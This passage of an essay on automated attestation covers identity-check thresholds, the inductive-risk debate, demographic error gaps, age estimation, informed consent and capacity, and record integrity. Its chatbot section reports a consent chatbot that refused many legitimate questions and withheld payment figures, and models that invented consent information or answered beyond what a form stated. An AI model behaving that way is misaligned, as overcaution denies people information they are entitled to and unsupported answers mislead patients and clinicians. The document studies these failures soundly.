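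Setting A turns away about 79 more genuine people and admits 15 fewer impostors, so it is better only if admitting an impostor is more than about 5.3 times (79.2/15) as bad as rejecting a genuine applicant. Facts about faces or documents can't determine how much worse it is. A clinic that posts opioids to patients might well think it is that much worse, but a library that lends novels probably would not.

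The same reasoning gives a rule for individual applicants. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) states it for factory approvals, but it works for people too. Let p be the probability that an applicant is an impostor, c_FA the cost of a false acceptance and c_FR the cost of a false rejection. Accepting the applicant has an expected cost of p × c_FA, and rejecting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FR. Accepting is the cheaper choice when

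p ≤ c_FR / (c_FA + c_FR)

If accepting an impostor is 5.3 times as bad as rejecting a genuine applicant, the provider should accept anyone whose chance of being an impostor is below about 16%. If it is 20 times as bad, the limit falls to about 5%.

The right setting also depends on how many impostors apply. If the 10,000 applicants included 10 impostors instead of 100, setting A would be better only if admitting an impostor were more than 53 times as bad as rejecting a genuine applicant. The provider may not know how many impostors apply, since it doesn't notice the ones it admits. Rejections are a poor guide too, because with 100 impostors, setting A rejects 95 of them and 99 genuine applicants. A clerk who treated every rejection as attempted fraud would be wrong slightly more than half the time.

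NIST's guidelines require software that compares an applicant's face with a claimed identity to have a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better and a false non-match rate of 1 in 100 or better. They allow software that inspects documents to accept up to a tenth of forgeries and reject up to a tenth of genuine documents. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reported in 2023 that a draft of the guidelines had tightened the false match rate from 1 in 1,000, partly because the technology had improved. It makes sense to demand more when accuracy becomes easier to achieve, but the harm from a stolen identity had not grown tenfold, so the figure reflects a judgment about what is worth asking of providers.

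The guidelines also separate identity from merits by not covering whether an applicant is entitled to a benefit. But an organisation can't sensibly decide how strict the identity check should be without knowing what an impostor could gain or damage. The guidelines offer three levels of assurance. At the highest, a trained agent must deal with the applicant in an on-site session and collect at least one biometric, such as a fingerprint.

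Once someone has set the threshold, the attestor can report whether a score reached it without making a value judgment, much as a red-light camera applies a grace period that someone else chose. But some applicants can't meet the usual requirements. A patient might have lost 30 kilograms since her passport photograph, or changed her name. For such applicants, the guidelines provide for "trusted referees", who are trained to make decisions based on risk. An attestor that did the referee's job would have to judge how much an error matters.

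### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers have long debated whether an expert can accept any factual claim without a value judgment. Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that it is impossible:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
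4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgments as part of their job.

Using examples from quality control, Rudner argued that we should demand strong evidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, and much less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The argument applies equally to an attestor deciding whether to accept that the person on the phone is the patient. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of being wrong in such a decision "inductive risk".

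*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas 2000) extended the argument to choices that scientists make long before they accept or reject a hypothesis. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats given the pollutant dioxin for two years. Pathologists evaluated the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists disagreed on some slides and settled them by majority vote. Calling every borderline growth harmless will make dioxin look safer, which could lead to weak regulation if the calls are wrong, while calling every one malignant risks imposing needless costs on industry.

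Douglas thinks values should affect how much evidence scientists demand, given the consequences of error, but should not count as evidence themselves. She also argues that scientists can't leave the consequences to others, because people treat what scientists say as authoritative and nobody outside the laboratory sees their earlier choices. Identity checks have borderline cases too, such as a passport with glare across the hologram. If the people who label training images call most of these "tampered", the software will learn to give worn but genuine passports low scores, whatever threshold the hospital later picks.

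### Reporting a score instead of a pass

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that accepting hypotheses is not a scientist's job. A scientist should report how probable a hypothesis is and let the people who act on it decide whether that is enough. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. The probability might be high enough to inoculate a pet monkey but too low to inoculate a child, so a scientist who only accepts or rejects the batch must give either the vet or the doctor the wrong answer. Applying the strictest standard to everyone does not help, because it is too strict for the monkey.

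On Jeffrey's view, an attestor should output a probability, not a pass. A library could then use the same identity check as a dam company whose operator wants to change how much water the dam releases (an example from Temoshok and colleagues). Each organisation would apply its own threshold to that probability.

Rudner had anticipated this move. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% accepts the hypothesis that it is 95%, and so must also decide that the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he conceded that Rudner's objection was one of the most serious difficulties for his own view, which needs a satisfactory theory of probability.

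The objection is more serious for software than for Jeffrey's ideal scientist, because a similarity score is not the probability that an applicant is genuine. Suppose genuine applicants get a certain score 20 times as often as impostors do. If 1% of applicants are impostors, someone with that score has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being one. If a criminal gang is attacking the service and 30% are impostors, the chance is about 1 in 50. Someone has to estimate the share of impostors and decide that the estimate is good enough before the system can print a probability.

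*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) avoids this problem by not insisting on probabilities. Betz grants that a scientist who must assert a plain hypothesis under uncertainty has to decide which risks of error are acceptable, and that the evidence can't settle this. But scientists can hedge instead, by reporting a range, listing the possibilities they can't rule out, or saying what follows if the reader accepts a certain error rate. Betz's model is the UN climate panel's guidance for writing its reports, under which the form of a finding depends on how well scientists understand the matter. When they understand it poorly, they can simply say so.

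Douglas replies, in a passage Betz quotes from her 2009 book, that deciding a statement of uncertainty is accurate enough is still a moral judgment, since it assumes that any remaining error does not matter. Betz responds that scientists can keep weakening a statement until it is as secure as "plutonium is toxic". Some doubt always remains, but it applies to every fact people rely on and makes no difference to their decisions.

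A hedged attestation might state that a named version of the software gave the pair a score of 0.83, that 1 in 10,000 pairs of strangers scored at least that high in the vendor's last test, and that the test included no forged images. Betz seems to be right about statements like these, since nobody needs to weigh a stolen identity against a rejected patient before accepting them. But a nurse with forty forms to process wants to know whether the patient signed, and may treat 0.83 as a pass because it looks high. Betz acknowledges a similar worry, that heavily qualified advice could lead to worse decisions or be ignored, and says it needs more investigation.

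Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion for advisers on practical grounds, partly by generalising his assumption about how they must report results. The hospital's form might offer only "high", "medium" and "low" confidence, so the attestor would have to fit 0.83 into one of them. The hospital could solve that by defining each level with a number. A harder problem for the hospital comes from Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, which argues that limiting values to the data and the final decision overlooks value-laden choices in an algorithm's design. For example, a developer who trains face-matching software has to decide how heavily to penalise each kind of mistake, and the software's output depends on that decision even if it is only a score.

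The philosophical dispute is still open. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, offers a new defence of Jeffrey, while Elliott, in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*, concludes that the ideal is very difficult to maintain in its traditional form. Attestation doesn't depend on the outcome, because it requires less than value-free science: the attestor must make no new value judgment about each applicant, and it must be possible to identify and question the people who chose the threshold and the training penalties. A score with its error rates meets that requirement, as does a pass under a published threshold, but an unexplained "identity confirmed" does not.

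### When error rates differ between groups

A single threshold can produce different error rates for different groups of people. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which summarises its tests of face recognition software, attributes the two kinds of error to different causes. False non-matches depend heavily on the quality of the photograph. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height gets a bad angle on very tall or very short people. False matches can differ between groups even when the pictures are excellent, for instance because the developer trained the software on too few faces from one group. Better lighting would not do much to reduce those differences.

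NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons between different people produce a false match overall. It then reports the best and worst rates across five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes, using several summary measures. The choice of measure can change which algorithm looks fairest. Suppose one algorithm has false match rates of 1 and 10 in a million for two groups, and another has rates of 50 and 100 in a million. The second is fairer by the ratio of worst to best, which is 2 compared with 10 for the first, although it exposes both groups to more false matches.

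SP 800-63-4 limits these gaps. A demographic group's error rate may be no more than 25% higher than the whole population's, so if the overall false non-match rate is 0.6%, no group's rate may exceed 0.75%. Providers must consider sex, age and skin tone where these affect performance, and publish their test results. They must also use one fixed threshold for everyone. Temoshok and colleagues say changing it for each group is not feasible.

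Someone still has to decide whether equal treatment means the same threshold for every group or the same false match rate. Suppose that, at one threshold, software falsely matches 2 in 100,000 pairs of strangers from group P and 8 in 100,000 from group Q, and fails to recognise 0.5% of genuine applicants in both groups. If the provider uses that threshold for both groups, members of Q are easier to impersonate. It could raise the threshold for Q alone until the false match rates are equal, but then it might turn away 1.5% of genuine applicants from Q, three times the rate for P.

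The guidelines would permit neither policy. If the groups are the same size, the overall false match rate is 5 in 100,000, which is well within the general limit, but the rate for Q is 60% above the overall rate. A separate threshold for Q would break the rule that everyone gets the same threshold. The provider would have to find better software, which is probably the best outcome if better software exists.

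But the 25% figure is also a choice, and so is comparing each group with the whole population instead of with the best-served group. If 73% of applicants belong to a group with a false non-match rate of 0.75% and the rest have a rate of 0.2%, the overall rate is about 0.6% and the system complies, even though the larger group fails nearly four times as often as the smaller one.

NIST acknowledges that which gap matters more depends on the use. When it announced its study of 18.27 million photographs in 2019, NIST's Patrick Grother said that a false non-match might only mean having to try again to unlock a phone. But the hospital's patient could lose her place in the trial if the second attempt also failed.

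False matches can do more damage when software searches for one face among many. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to face recognition errors by March 2026. It also reports that federal regulators banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using the technology in its stores for five years, noting higher false positive rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities. Under SP 800-63-4, a provider that searches a database for duplicate applicants may not refuse anyone because of a match until a person has reviewed it, since two accounts with nearly the same face might belong to twins.

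### Estimating age from a face

An attestor with a reliable date of birth can check whether someone has turned 18. Age estimation software only estimates how old a person looks from their face, and a shop or website then treats that estimate as if it settled the person's legal status. Nothing visible changes on an eighteenth birthday, so even excellent software will make mistakes about people close to 18.

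The usual remedy is to add a margin. Under a policy called "Challenge 25", a shop asks anyone who looks younger than 25 for identification, although the legal age is 18. If the software's age estimates are right on average and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years, about 43% of people aged seventeen and a half would pass a cutoff of 18. Raising the cutoff to 25 would reduce that to 0.6%, but about 95% of 20-year-olds would then have to show identification.

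Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* (2026) reports that average errors and gaps between demographic groups are falling among the newest algorithms. In NIST's May 2026 results, the lowest false positive rate for Challenge 25 was 0.017, with a margin of error of 0.010. At that rate, the best algorithm would place roughly 17 in every 1,000 under-age people above the cutoff and let them through.

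Whether 17 is acceptable depends on what they get access to and on how much the check burdens adults. Showing a driving licence to buy beer is a small nuisance. The same margin is a bigger burden for an adult who has no licence or would rather not send it to a pornography site. A chat service for children needs the margin in the other direction, because its worst mistake is to admit an adult who looks 16.

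An attestor could report that the software estimated an age of 27 from a face, and how often it gives people under 18 an estimate that high. If it reports "over 18", it presents a guess as a fact about the person's birth date. A shop can correct the guess by asking for a document, but some people have none. Suppose a migration office uses the software on a young man without papers who says he is 17, and the estimate is 21. With a high cutoff, the office would place some adults in housing with children, and with a low one it would place some children in housing with adults. It has to decide which mistake is worse before it can use the estimate.

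## Consent: what a signature does not show

Even if the identity check confirms that the patient herself signed the form, she may not have consented in any sense worth protecting. Her signature would look the same if she believed that the trial drug was a proven cure, or if she signed because her son threatened to stop visiting her.

### The elements of consent

A common analysis, discussed in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) by the philosophers Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, breaks consent into five elements. Someone tells the patient what she needs to know (disclosure), and she takes it in (understanding). She is able to make the decision (capacity), other people do not control it (voluntariness), and she gives permission (authorisation). *Is Consent-GPT valid?* (Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same list for surgery. At the hospital, each element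 has a part that an attestor can check and a part that requires judgment.

| Element | Checkable | Requires judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Staff sent version 4 of the information sheet | Whether it covered the risks that matter to this patient |
| Understanding | She answered eight of ten quiz questions correctly | Whether she realises that the drug may not help her |
| Capacity | A named doctor recorded that she had capacity | Whether the doctor was right |
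| Voluntariness | She signed with no relative in the room | Whether her son left her a real choice |
| Authorisation | Her signature is on the form | Whether the form covers what researchers later do with her data |

The checkable facts are only evidence for the judgments beside them. A patient can pass a quiz by repeating the sheet's wording, while another who forgets the drug's name may know exactly what she is risking. The law has also made adequate disclosure harder to establish from checkable facts. British doctors could once rely on their professional judgment about what to tell patients. Since the *Montgomery* ruling of 2015, as Allen and colleagues explain, they have had to find out which risks matter to each patient. A small risk of permanent hoarseness matters far more to a singer than to most people, so no fixed list of risks can guarantee adequate disclosure.

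Faden and Beauchamp also pointed out that "informed consent" can mean either that a person autonomously authorised something or that someone obtained her permission in the way an institution's rules require. A patient who signed after 22 hours when the rules required 24 may have consented in the first sense but not the second. An attestor can certify only the second kind of consent, which a patient may have given without the first if she wrongly thought the drug was a cure.

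### How a choice was made, and what was chosen

On procedural accounts of autonomy, whether a choice is a person's own depends on how she came to make it, whatever she chose. Harry Frankfurt compared a person's desires with her desires about those desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but wishes that this craving did not move him, whereas a willing addict is happy to act on it. Gerald Dworkin added that a person must be able to reflect on her desires and change them, and must not have been manipulated into endorsing them. For John Christman, a desire is a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it on learning how she came to have it, and if her beliefs and desires do not obviously contradict each other.

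Substantive accounts of autonomy add a requirement about the content of the choice or the standing of the person who makes it. Paul Benson argued that an autonomous person must regard herself as worthy to act and to answer for what she does. Natalie Stoljar argued that a preference resting on an oppressive norm can fail to be autonomous even if the person endorses it. Marina Oshana argued that autonomy depends on social position, so a person whom others can overrule at any time lacks it, however content she is.

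Suppose the patient believes that a good mother does what her eldest son says, and she signs because he wants her to. On Christman's view, her consent may well be valid, as long as she would still accept the belief after thinking about her upbringing. Stoljar would object to the belief itself. Oshana would ask what would have happened if the patient had refused.

The procedural accounts suit an attestor in one respect, because they do not require anyone to approve of what the patient chose. But an attestor cannot always check whether their conditions are met. To apply Christman's account, someone has to predict how the patient would react to facts about her own childhood, and an attestor cannot check that prediction against a hospital log.

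### Can a capacity test be neutral?

Lawmakers have tried harder to keep values out of capacity than out of any other element of consent. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. An unwise decision does not by itself show incapacity under the Act.

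Freyenhagen and O'Shea argue in *Hidden Substance* that a test of capacity cannot both identify the right people and stay neutral, by which they mean holding a patient only to values that she accepts or would reasonably accept. They describe two patients. Lucy has severe anorexia, may soon die of it, and would rather die than gain weight. Roger has schizophrenia and diabetes, and refuses medicine because he believes he is God and cannot fall ill. Freyenhagen and O'Shea expect most readers to agree that neither has the capacity to decide about treatment.

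They then apply four neutral tests, and Lucy passes them all. Her beliefs and desires do not contradict each other. Her values belong to her enduring identity, and she would say that a person without her anorexia was not really her. If therapy traced her wish to be thin to overbearing parents, she might keep the wish and even be glad to understand it. She may be unable to make herself eat, but Martin Luther supposedly said that he could do no other, and people do not think this made his stand less his own. Explaining what is wrong with Lucy's decision seems to require saying that thinness is not worth dying for, a value judgment she rejects.

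Ruling that people with a mental disorder lack capacity is a poor solution, because many of them make good decisions and, as Freyenhagen and O'Shea show, diagnosis involves value judgments of its own. The criteria for one personality disorder include "undue preoccupation with productivity", and a psychiatrist has to decide how much is undue.

Banner (2012), in *Unreasonable reasons*, finds the problem in the words "use or weigh". If a man at a crossing is told that a lorry is running the red lights and then steps in front of it, an observer would conclude that he had not used the information, because it should have stopped him. Banner thinks capacity requires only that the decision could reasonably follow from the information and from what the patient believes and values, not that the decision be good. But the assessor still has to decide what is reasonable. One of Banner's examples is a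 woman with chronic depression who can discuss an operation to remove a tumour and knows that she will probably die without it, but does not care whether she lives.

Standardised interviews make assessors more consistent without removing this judgment. Banner reports that the widely used MacArthur tool produces high agreement between assessors, but also that developers calibrate such tools against expert clinicians' opinions. Assessors who agree may therefore be applying the same experts' values.

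The best defence of neutral tests is that if assessors may consider whether a decision is good, patients who disagree with their doctors will tend to fail. In 2015 an English court considered a woman known as C, who had damaged her kidneys in a suicide attempt and was refusing dialysis. The judge found that she had capacity. 39 Essex Chambers' *Kings College NHS Foundation Trust v C and V* reproduces his warning that assessing the merit of a refusal risks "penalising individuality and demanding conformity" in a society that tolerates many views. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed dissidents with "delusions of reformism". A defender of neutrality could accept a test that sometimes passes a patient like Lucy, because it protects everyone else who makes an unpopular choice.

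Freyenhagen and O'Shea reply that accepting this drawback is not neutral either, since some people think that human dignity sometimes matters more than liberty. That is true, but the objection is weaker than they suggest. A legislature can take a side on that question once, in public, just as it can choose to have officials follow the text of a rule, and the assessor then adds no values of her own. Freyenhagen moves toward this view in *Autonomy's Substance*, arguing that what matters in a liberal society is whether reasonable people can accept the values in an account of autonomy.

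The existing tests don't meet even this modest standard, because "use or weigh" leaves the assessor to choose the values in each case. Hass likewise finds in *Reasonableness in Capacity Law* that the law has no standard for distinguishing a severely unreasonable belief from an ordinary false one. Freyenhagen and O'Shea want the public to debate and publish the norms behind capacity assessments, giving extra weight to the views of people who have had the disorders in question. They also want a very high threshold for treating anyone against their will. Publishing the norms would at least let a patient see which one she had failed to meet, although many of the norms would still need interpretation.

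### Refusal, money and unread terms

English judges have said that a competent patient may refuse treatment "for any reason, rational or irrational, or for no reason at all". The line comes from *Re MB* (1997), in which a woman refused the anaesthetic for a caesarean because she was terrified of needles. The court found that she lacked capacity. According to Freyenhagen and O'Shea, judges commonly endorse the right in general and then find that the patient before them can't exercise it.

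Banner describes *Re C* (1994), in which a man with schizophrenia who believed he was a world-famous doctor refused to let surgeons amputate a gangrenous limb. The court found him competent because the delusion had not affected this decision. Roger also has delusions about who he is and refuses treatment that doctors think he needs, but he refuses because of his delusions. Telling the two cases apart requires working out why each man refused. An attestor that treated either the diagnosis or the refusal as a sign of incapacity would wrongly judge the man in *Re C* incapable.

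Money raises a similar problem for voluntariness. Suppose the trial pays £3,000 and the patient is three months behind with her rent. An attestor can confirm that the payment is below the ethics committee's cap, but that does not settle whether the offer makes her choice less free. It gives her an option she did not have before. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that a proposal coerces someone when refusing it would leave her worse off than she has a right to be. By this test, the hospital would be coercing her if it threatened to end her ordinary care unless she enrolled, because she is entitled to that care. If she has no insurance and the trial is her only chance of treatment, whether the offer is coercive depends on whether anyone already owed her treatment.

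The payment could also be so large that she stops thinking about the risks, which is a different worry from coercion. A low cap reduces that danger but also means paying poor people less for taking the same risk. The committee has to choose between these concerns when it sets the cap, and a certificate that the trial stayed within the cap does not show whether the committee chose well.

Unread terms weaken both disclosure and understanding. *Consent-GPT* (Allen, Earp and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that people tend to scroll through digital consent forms to reach the signature box. A log might show that a patient had a 15-page form open for 40 seconds. An attestor can report the 40 seconds, and any reader can infer that she did not read the form. She may still have consented, for example by telling her doctor that she trusted him and would rather not hear the details, which many people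 think a patient is entitled to do. Someone who clicks "agree" to use an app has probably authorised the ordinary service, but hardly the sale of her voice recordings under a clause on page 12.

### Should riskier choices demand more capacity?

In *Deciding for Others* (1989), Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued for a sliding scale, in which the standard of capacity rises with the expected harm of the patient's choice. Any standard will sometimes let a confused patient harm herself and sometimes overrule a competent one, and the first mistake is worse when the choice is more dangerous. A patient with meningitis might then have enough capacity to accept antibiotics but not enough to refuse them.

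Critics such as the philosopher Mark Wicclair doubt this asymmetry. Accepting and refusing the same drug seem to involve the same information and mental abilities, so a patient who understands enough to say yes should understand enough to say no. On this view, danger is a reason to assess her more carefully, and perhaps to overrule her, but it does not change her mental abilities. If doctors say that she lacks capacity when they mean that her choice is too dangerous to allow, they present a paternalistic decision as a finding about her.

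The objection works against the sliding scale as an account of what capacity is, but less well against it as a policy about how much evidence of capacity to demand, since more evidence is worth having when a mistake could kill someone. Either way, an attestor applying Buchanan and Brock's version would have to consider the merits of the patient's decision, because it would need to know what she chose and how bad that choice was for her. An ethics committee could instead set a required standard for each treatment in advance, and the attestor could report whether the assessment met it. But the patient would then need to meet the same standard to accept treatment as to refuse it, so the hospital would give up the asymmetry that Buchanan and Brock defended.

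### Handing the conversation to a chatbot

Some proposals would have an AI system conduct the consent conversation. Allen and colleagues (2023) imagine a patient, Jane, who has decided with her doctor to have her fallopian tubes tied. In the weeks before surgery, an app called Consent-GPT explains the operation and answers her questions. The app sends a transcript to Jane and her surgeon, and the surgeon briefly confirms her consent on the day of the operation.

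The app would take consent in place of a junior doctor, and Allen and colleagues make a good case that junior doctors often do this badly. They cite a survey of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology in which nearly 90% had taken consent for a procedure without knowing enough about its risks. They assume that the patient is competent and acting voluntarily. Like the junior doctor, the app would not formally assess her capacity, voluntariness or understanding, but the surgeon would if something seemed wrong.

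That division is hard to maintain in practice. In a simulated conversation, Jane writes that she is unsure about the operation but does not want to upset her partner. The chatbot kindly tells her that the decision should be primarily about her, and suggests talking to her partner and perhaps a counsellor. A surgeon who read the transcript would see this exchange. But under the proposal, the app refers a concern to the clinician only if it can't address the concern sufficiently itself, so it has to judge whether its reassurance was enough, which is a judgment about voluntariness. Sending every mention of another person's wishes to the surgeon would be safer, though many of those mentions would only describe a supportive partner.

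In the 2025 study, Allen and colleagues tested public views of such consent. They showed 376 people in the UK the same conversation about gallbladder surgery and said the patient had talked to a surgeon, a junior doctor or Consent-GPT. In all three versions the surgeon checked the consent before operating. The share who strongly agreed that the consent was valid was 86% for the surgeon, 89% for the junior doctor and 63% for the AI. Only 60% would have been satisfied with the AI process, compared with at least 93% for either human. The patient who used the app had two weeks to do so, while the others had ten minutes on the morning of surgery, which should if anything have favoured the AI. The ratings don't show whether such a patient would have understood or chosen freely, but they suggest that people will trust a certificate less if they know a chatbot held the conversation.

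A consent chatbot also has to avoid influencing the decision. In *RESPECT*, Giorgi, Ryan and Kim (2026) built one for research studies that answers from approved documents and filters out questions it should not answer. They tested it with 36 legitimate questions and 100 that it should refuse because they were misleading, ambiguous, ethically inappropriate or off the subject. It refused 97 of the 100 but answered only about 25 of the 36 legitimate questions. GPT-4, given the consent form directly, refused 90 and answered all 36. Without the filter, the chatbot refused 94 and answered about 31, so the filter prevented three bad answers but also about six proper ones. The chatbot also avoided giving exact payment figures when asked, although participants are entitled to that information. The team did not test the chatbot's effect on participants.

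Chatbots can help patients understand a procedure. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised trial in which patients who could question GPT-3 about a heart examination understood the examination's risks better than those who had only the usual talk with a physician. But a chatbot can explain a procedure without checking that the patient has understood. In *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information* (2025), which concerned cancer surgery, only one chatbot answer tried to find out whether the patient was following.

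The explanation can also be wrong. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity* (2026) compared consent information written by a DeepSeek model and by physicians for 70 patients. Blinded reviewers gave the model's texts a median quality score of 60 and the physicians' 50, but 27% of the model's texts contained invented information and none of the physicians' did. An attestor that only checked whether a text covered risks, benefits and alternatives might pass all of the texts, including those with invented information.

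### Models that assess capacity and read consent forms

Other researchers have asked models to make the judgments that doctors would still make under Consent-GPT. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues (2026) wrote summaries of 234 people whom Turkish courts had sent for assessment. They compared recommendations from ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet with those of a medical board. Gemini agreed with the board most often, in 86.3% of cases, but recommending full guardianship for everyone would have matched the board in 65.8%.

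The models did worst on the 27 people for whom the board had recommended guardianship under Article 408 of the Turkish Civil Code, which lets adults request guardianship when age, disability or illness leaves them unable to manage their affairs. The models matched the board's recommendation in only about 30% of these cases, and most often recommended full guardianship for mental illness instead. The summaries did not record whether the person had made a request, because the court files did not consistently include it. The models had the text of the article, so they could have detected that a decisive fact was missing, but the instructions required them to pick one of five outcomes, none of which was "cannot tell". Aydogan and colleagues blame both the missing fact and the models' tendency to give too much weight to a diagnosis, but their study design can't separate the two. Because of this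 error, a person who asked for help could lose rights.

Models don't always fill such gaps when they have another option. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (2026), ten models rated transcripts of simulated psychiatric interviews on a scale that included "not assessable". They chose that rating for 19.4% of the items that a rater could judge from a transcript, compared with 11.4% for clinicians who had watched recordings. The clinicians reported symptoms that were not there more often than the models did.

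A model that has the option of answering "not applicable" may still fill in an answer the form does not give. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse* (Amugongo, Schaller and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 read 488 blank consent forms and answered 21 questions about how researchers could reuse patients' data. For most questions it could answer yes, no or "not applicable", which included cases where the form did not mention the matter. It was right 89.6% of the time, but it answered every question correctly for only 186 forms (38%). In almost half of its errors, it answered yes or no when the correct answer was "not applicable". This is silent value completion, and it is hard to spot because the model supported its answers with real passages from the form. The model also failed to identify other restrictions on reuse in 98 of the 108 forms that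 contained them.

The team found a sensible remedy for part of this problem. Some forms say that researchers may use the data "strictly for the purposes described". The experts decided that these forms do not permit any use they don't mention, and wrote that into the system as a rule. This is still a judgment, but anyone who disagrees with it can now find it. After this and other changes to the instructions, accuracy on a final set of 104 forms was 92.1%.

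### Consent to a cloned voice

Companies that clone voices have a particular reason to check consent, since a few seconds of someone's speech may be enough to imitate them. Microsoft requires customers of its custom voice service to supply a recording in which the speaker gives their name and acknowledges that a named company will make a synthetic version of their voice. Software then compares that recording with the training audio. Other companies have relied on little more than the customer's word that the speaker had agreed, as Consumer Reports found with four of the six voice-cloning products it tested in 2025.

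A matching statement is good evidence that the speaker said the words, unless someone made it with a voice clone from another service. Asking the speaker to read a sentence chosen at random during recording makes it harder to replay old audio, though a clone that works live could read that too. Even a genuine statement leaves open what the speaker has permitted. An actor who agrees to have her voice dubbed into Spanish for one film has not agreed to advertise a casino. The 2023 agreement between the Hollywood studios and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA requires a "reasonably specific" description of how a studio will use a digital replica. An attestor can't check whether a description is "reasonably specific", but it could check each use against a list that names the film, the language and an end date.

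Biometric checks have the same limits, and a voice or face match doesn't show whether someone was pressured to consent. A background actor can read out a consent statement perfectly even if she would lose a day's work by refusing to let the studio scan her.

### What a certificate of consent is worth

An attestor that certifies only the steps can avoid judging whether a patient understood, had capacity or acted freely, as long as somebody else makes those judgments and the certificate names that person. The hospital's certificate might state that staff sent version 4 of the information sheet 24 hours and 42 minutes before the patient signed, that she had it open for eleven minutes, and that she got eight of ten quiz questions right but missed the one about whether the drug is proven. It would name the doctor who recorded that she had capacity, and state that the system had not assessed her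 understanding, her capacity or whether she acted freely.

Such a certificate is useful because hospitals often skip or rush these steps. Allen and colleagues cite a survey of 550 British surgeons in which 49% finished consent discussions in ten minutes or less. A dated record would reveal such short discussions, and it would help a patient who later said that nobody had warned her. The missed quiz question is more useful than the total score because the doctor can ask about it. The certificate is much less useful if the chatbot that held the conversation also fills in the field recording that the patient understood.

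A certificate that the consent procedure was followed is weak evidence that the patient autonomously authorised her enrolment. To judge how weak, the hospital would need to know how often patients with a complete record had still misunderstood the trial or given in to pressure. It could interview a random sample of them in private a week later. If one in 50 thought that the drug was a proven cure, the ethics committee could decide whether that was tolerable. If one in five did, the hospital should change how it explains the trial, even though every certificate was accurate.

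If a patient writes in a note that her son told her to sign, the attesting system should quote the note on the certificate and send it to a clinician. The hospital's rules should require the certificate to be withheld until that clinician has talked to the patient alone and recorded the result. Spotting such notes takes some interpretation, since "my son told me to sign" differs from "my son thinks it's a good idea". But the hospital can tell the system to pass on both, because a false alarm leads only to a short conversation, while missing a real case could put a woman in a drug trial against her will.

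## Record integrity: unaltered, complete and true

A consent certificate is only as reliable as the hospital's records, because the system that issues it has no direct evidence that anyone sent the information sheet or assessed the patient. Saying that a record "has integrity" can mean four different things. Suppose the trial excludes anyone whose blood potassium is above 5.5 millimoles per litre, since high potassium can stop the heart, and the patient's record shows 4.1.

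| Claim | For the potassium reading | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Nobody has changed it since 08:20 on 3 March | Almost nothing |
| Source | It came from the laboratory's analyser | Whose keys and certificates to trust |
| Complete | The record leaves out nothing that belongs in it | What belongs in it |
| True | The patient's potassium was 4.1 | Whether the evidence ties the reading to her |

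The reading is false, although nobody lied and every machine worked properly. A nurse swapped the labels on two tubes, so 4.1 is another patient's result and this patient's should be 6.1.

### How the false reading passes every check

The laboratory's computer first calculates a hash, a short string that a fixed formula produces from the contents of a file. A toy formula might join the patient's number to the reading, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. Patient 417 with a reading of 4.1 becomes 41741, which leaves 31. If someone later changes the reading to 6.1, the number becomes 41761, which leaves 51, and the mismatch reveals the change. The toy formula is easy to defeat, since patient 418 with a reading of 3.8 also leaves 31. A real hash function such as SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible outputs, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. American courts accept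 a certificate that a copy's hash matches the original's because, according to the rule-makers' explanation reproduced by Law Journal Newsletters (2018), two files with the same hash are very unlikely to differ.

A hash does not protect a record if the person who changes the record can also replace the stored hash. The laboratory therefore adds a digital signature. It uses a secret private key to calculate a value from the hash, and anyone can check that value with the matching public key. A certificate from an outside authority links the public key to the laboratory. If the check passes, someone with the laboratory's private key signed exactly this record, though that person may have stolen the key. The reader also has to decide which authorities to trust, usually by adopting a published list.

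The laboratory then sends the hash to a time-stamping authority, which signs it together with the time, 08:20. This proves that the record existed by 08:20, but not that the blood test happened when the record says it did. The hospital also enters the record in an append-only log, where each entry contains the hash of the one before. Changing an old entry changes every later hash, so anyone who kept a recent hash can detect the change. IETF's *SCITT Architecture* (2022), a draft from the organisation that develops internet standards, proposes that independent auditors check such logs, so that people need not simply trust the operator. Public logs of website certificates already make fraudulent certificates visible, but they do not stop anyone from issuing them, as the vendor Evertrust explains.

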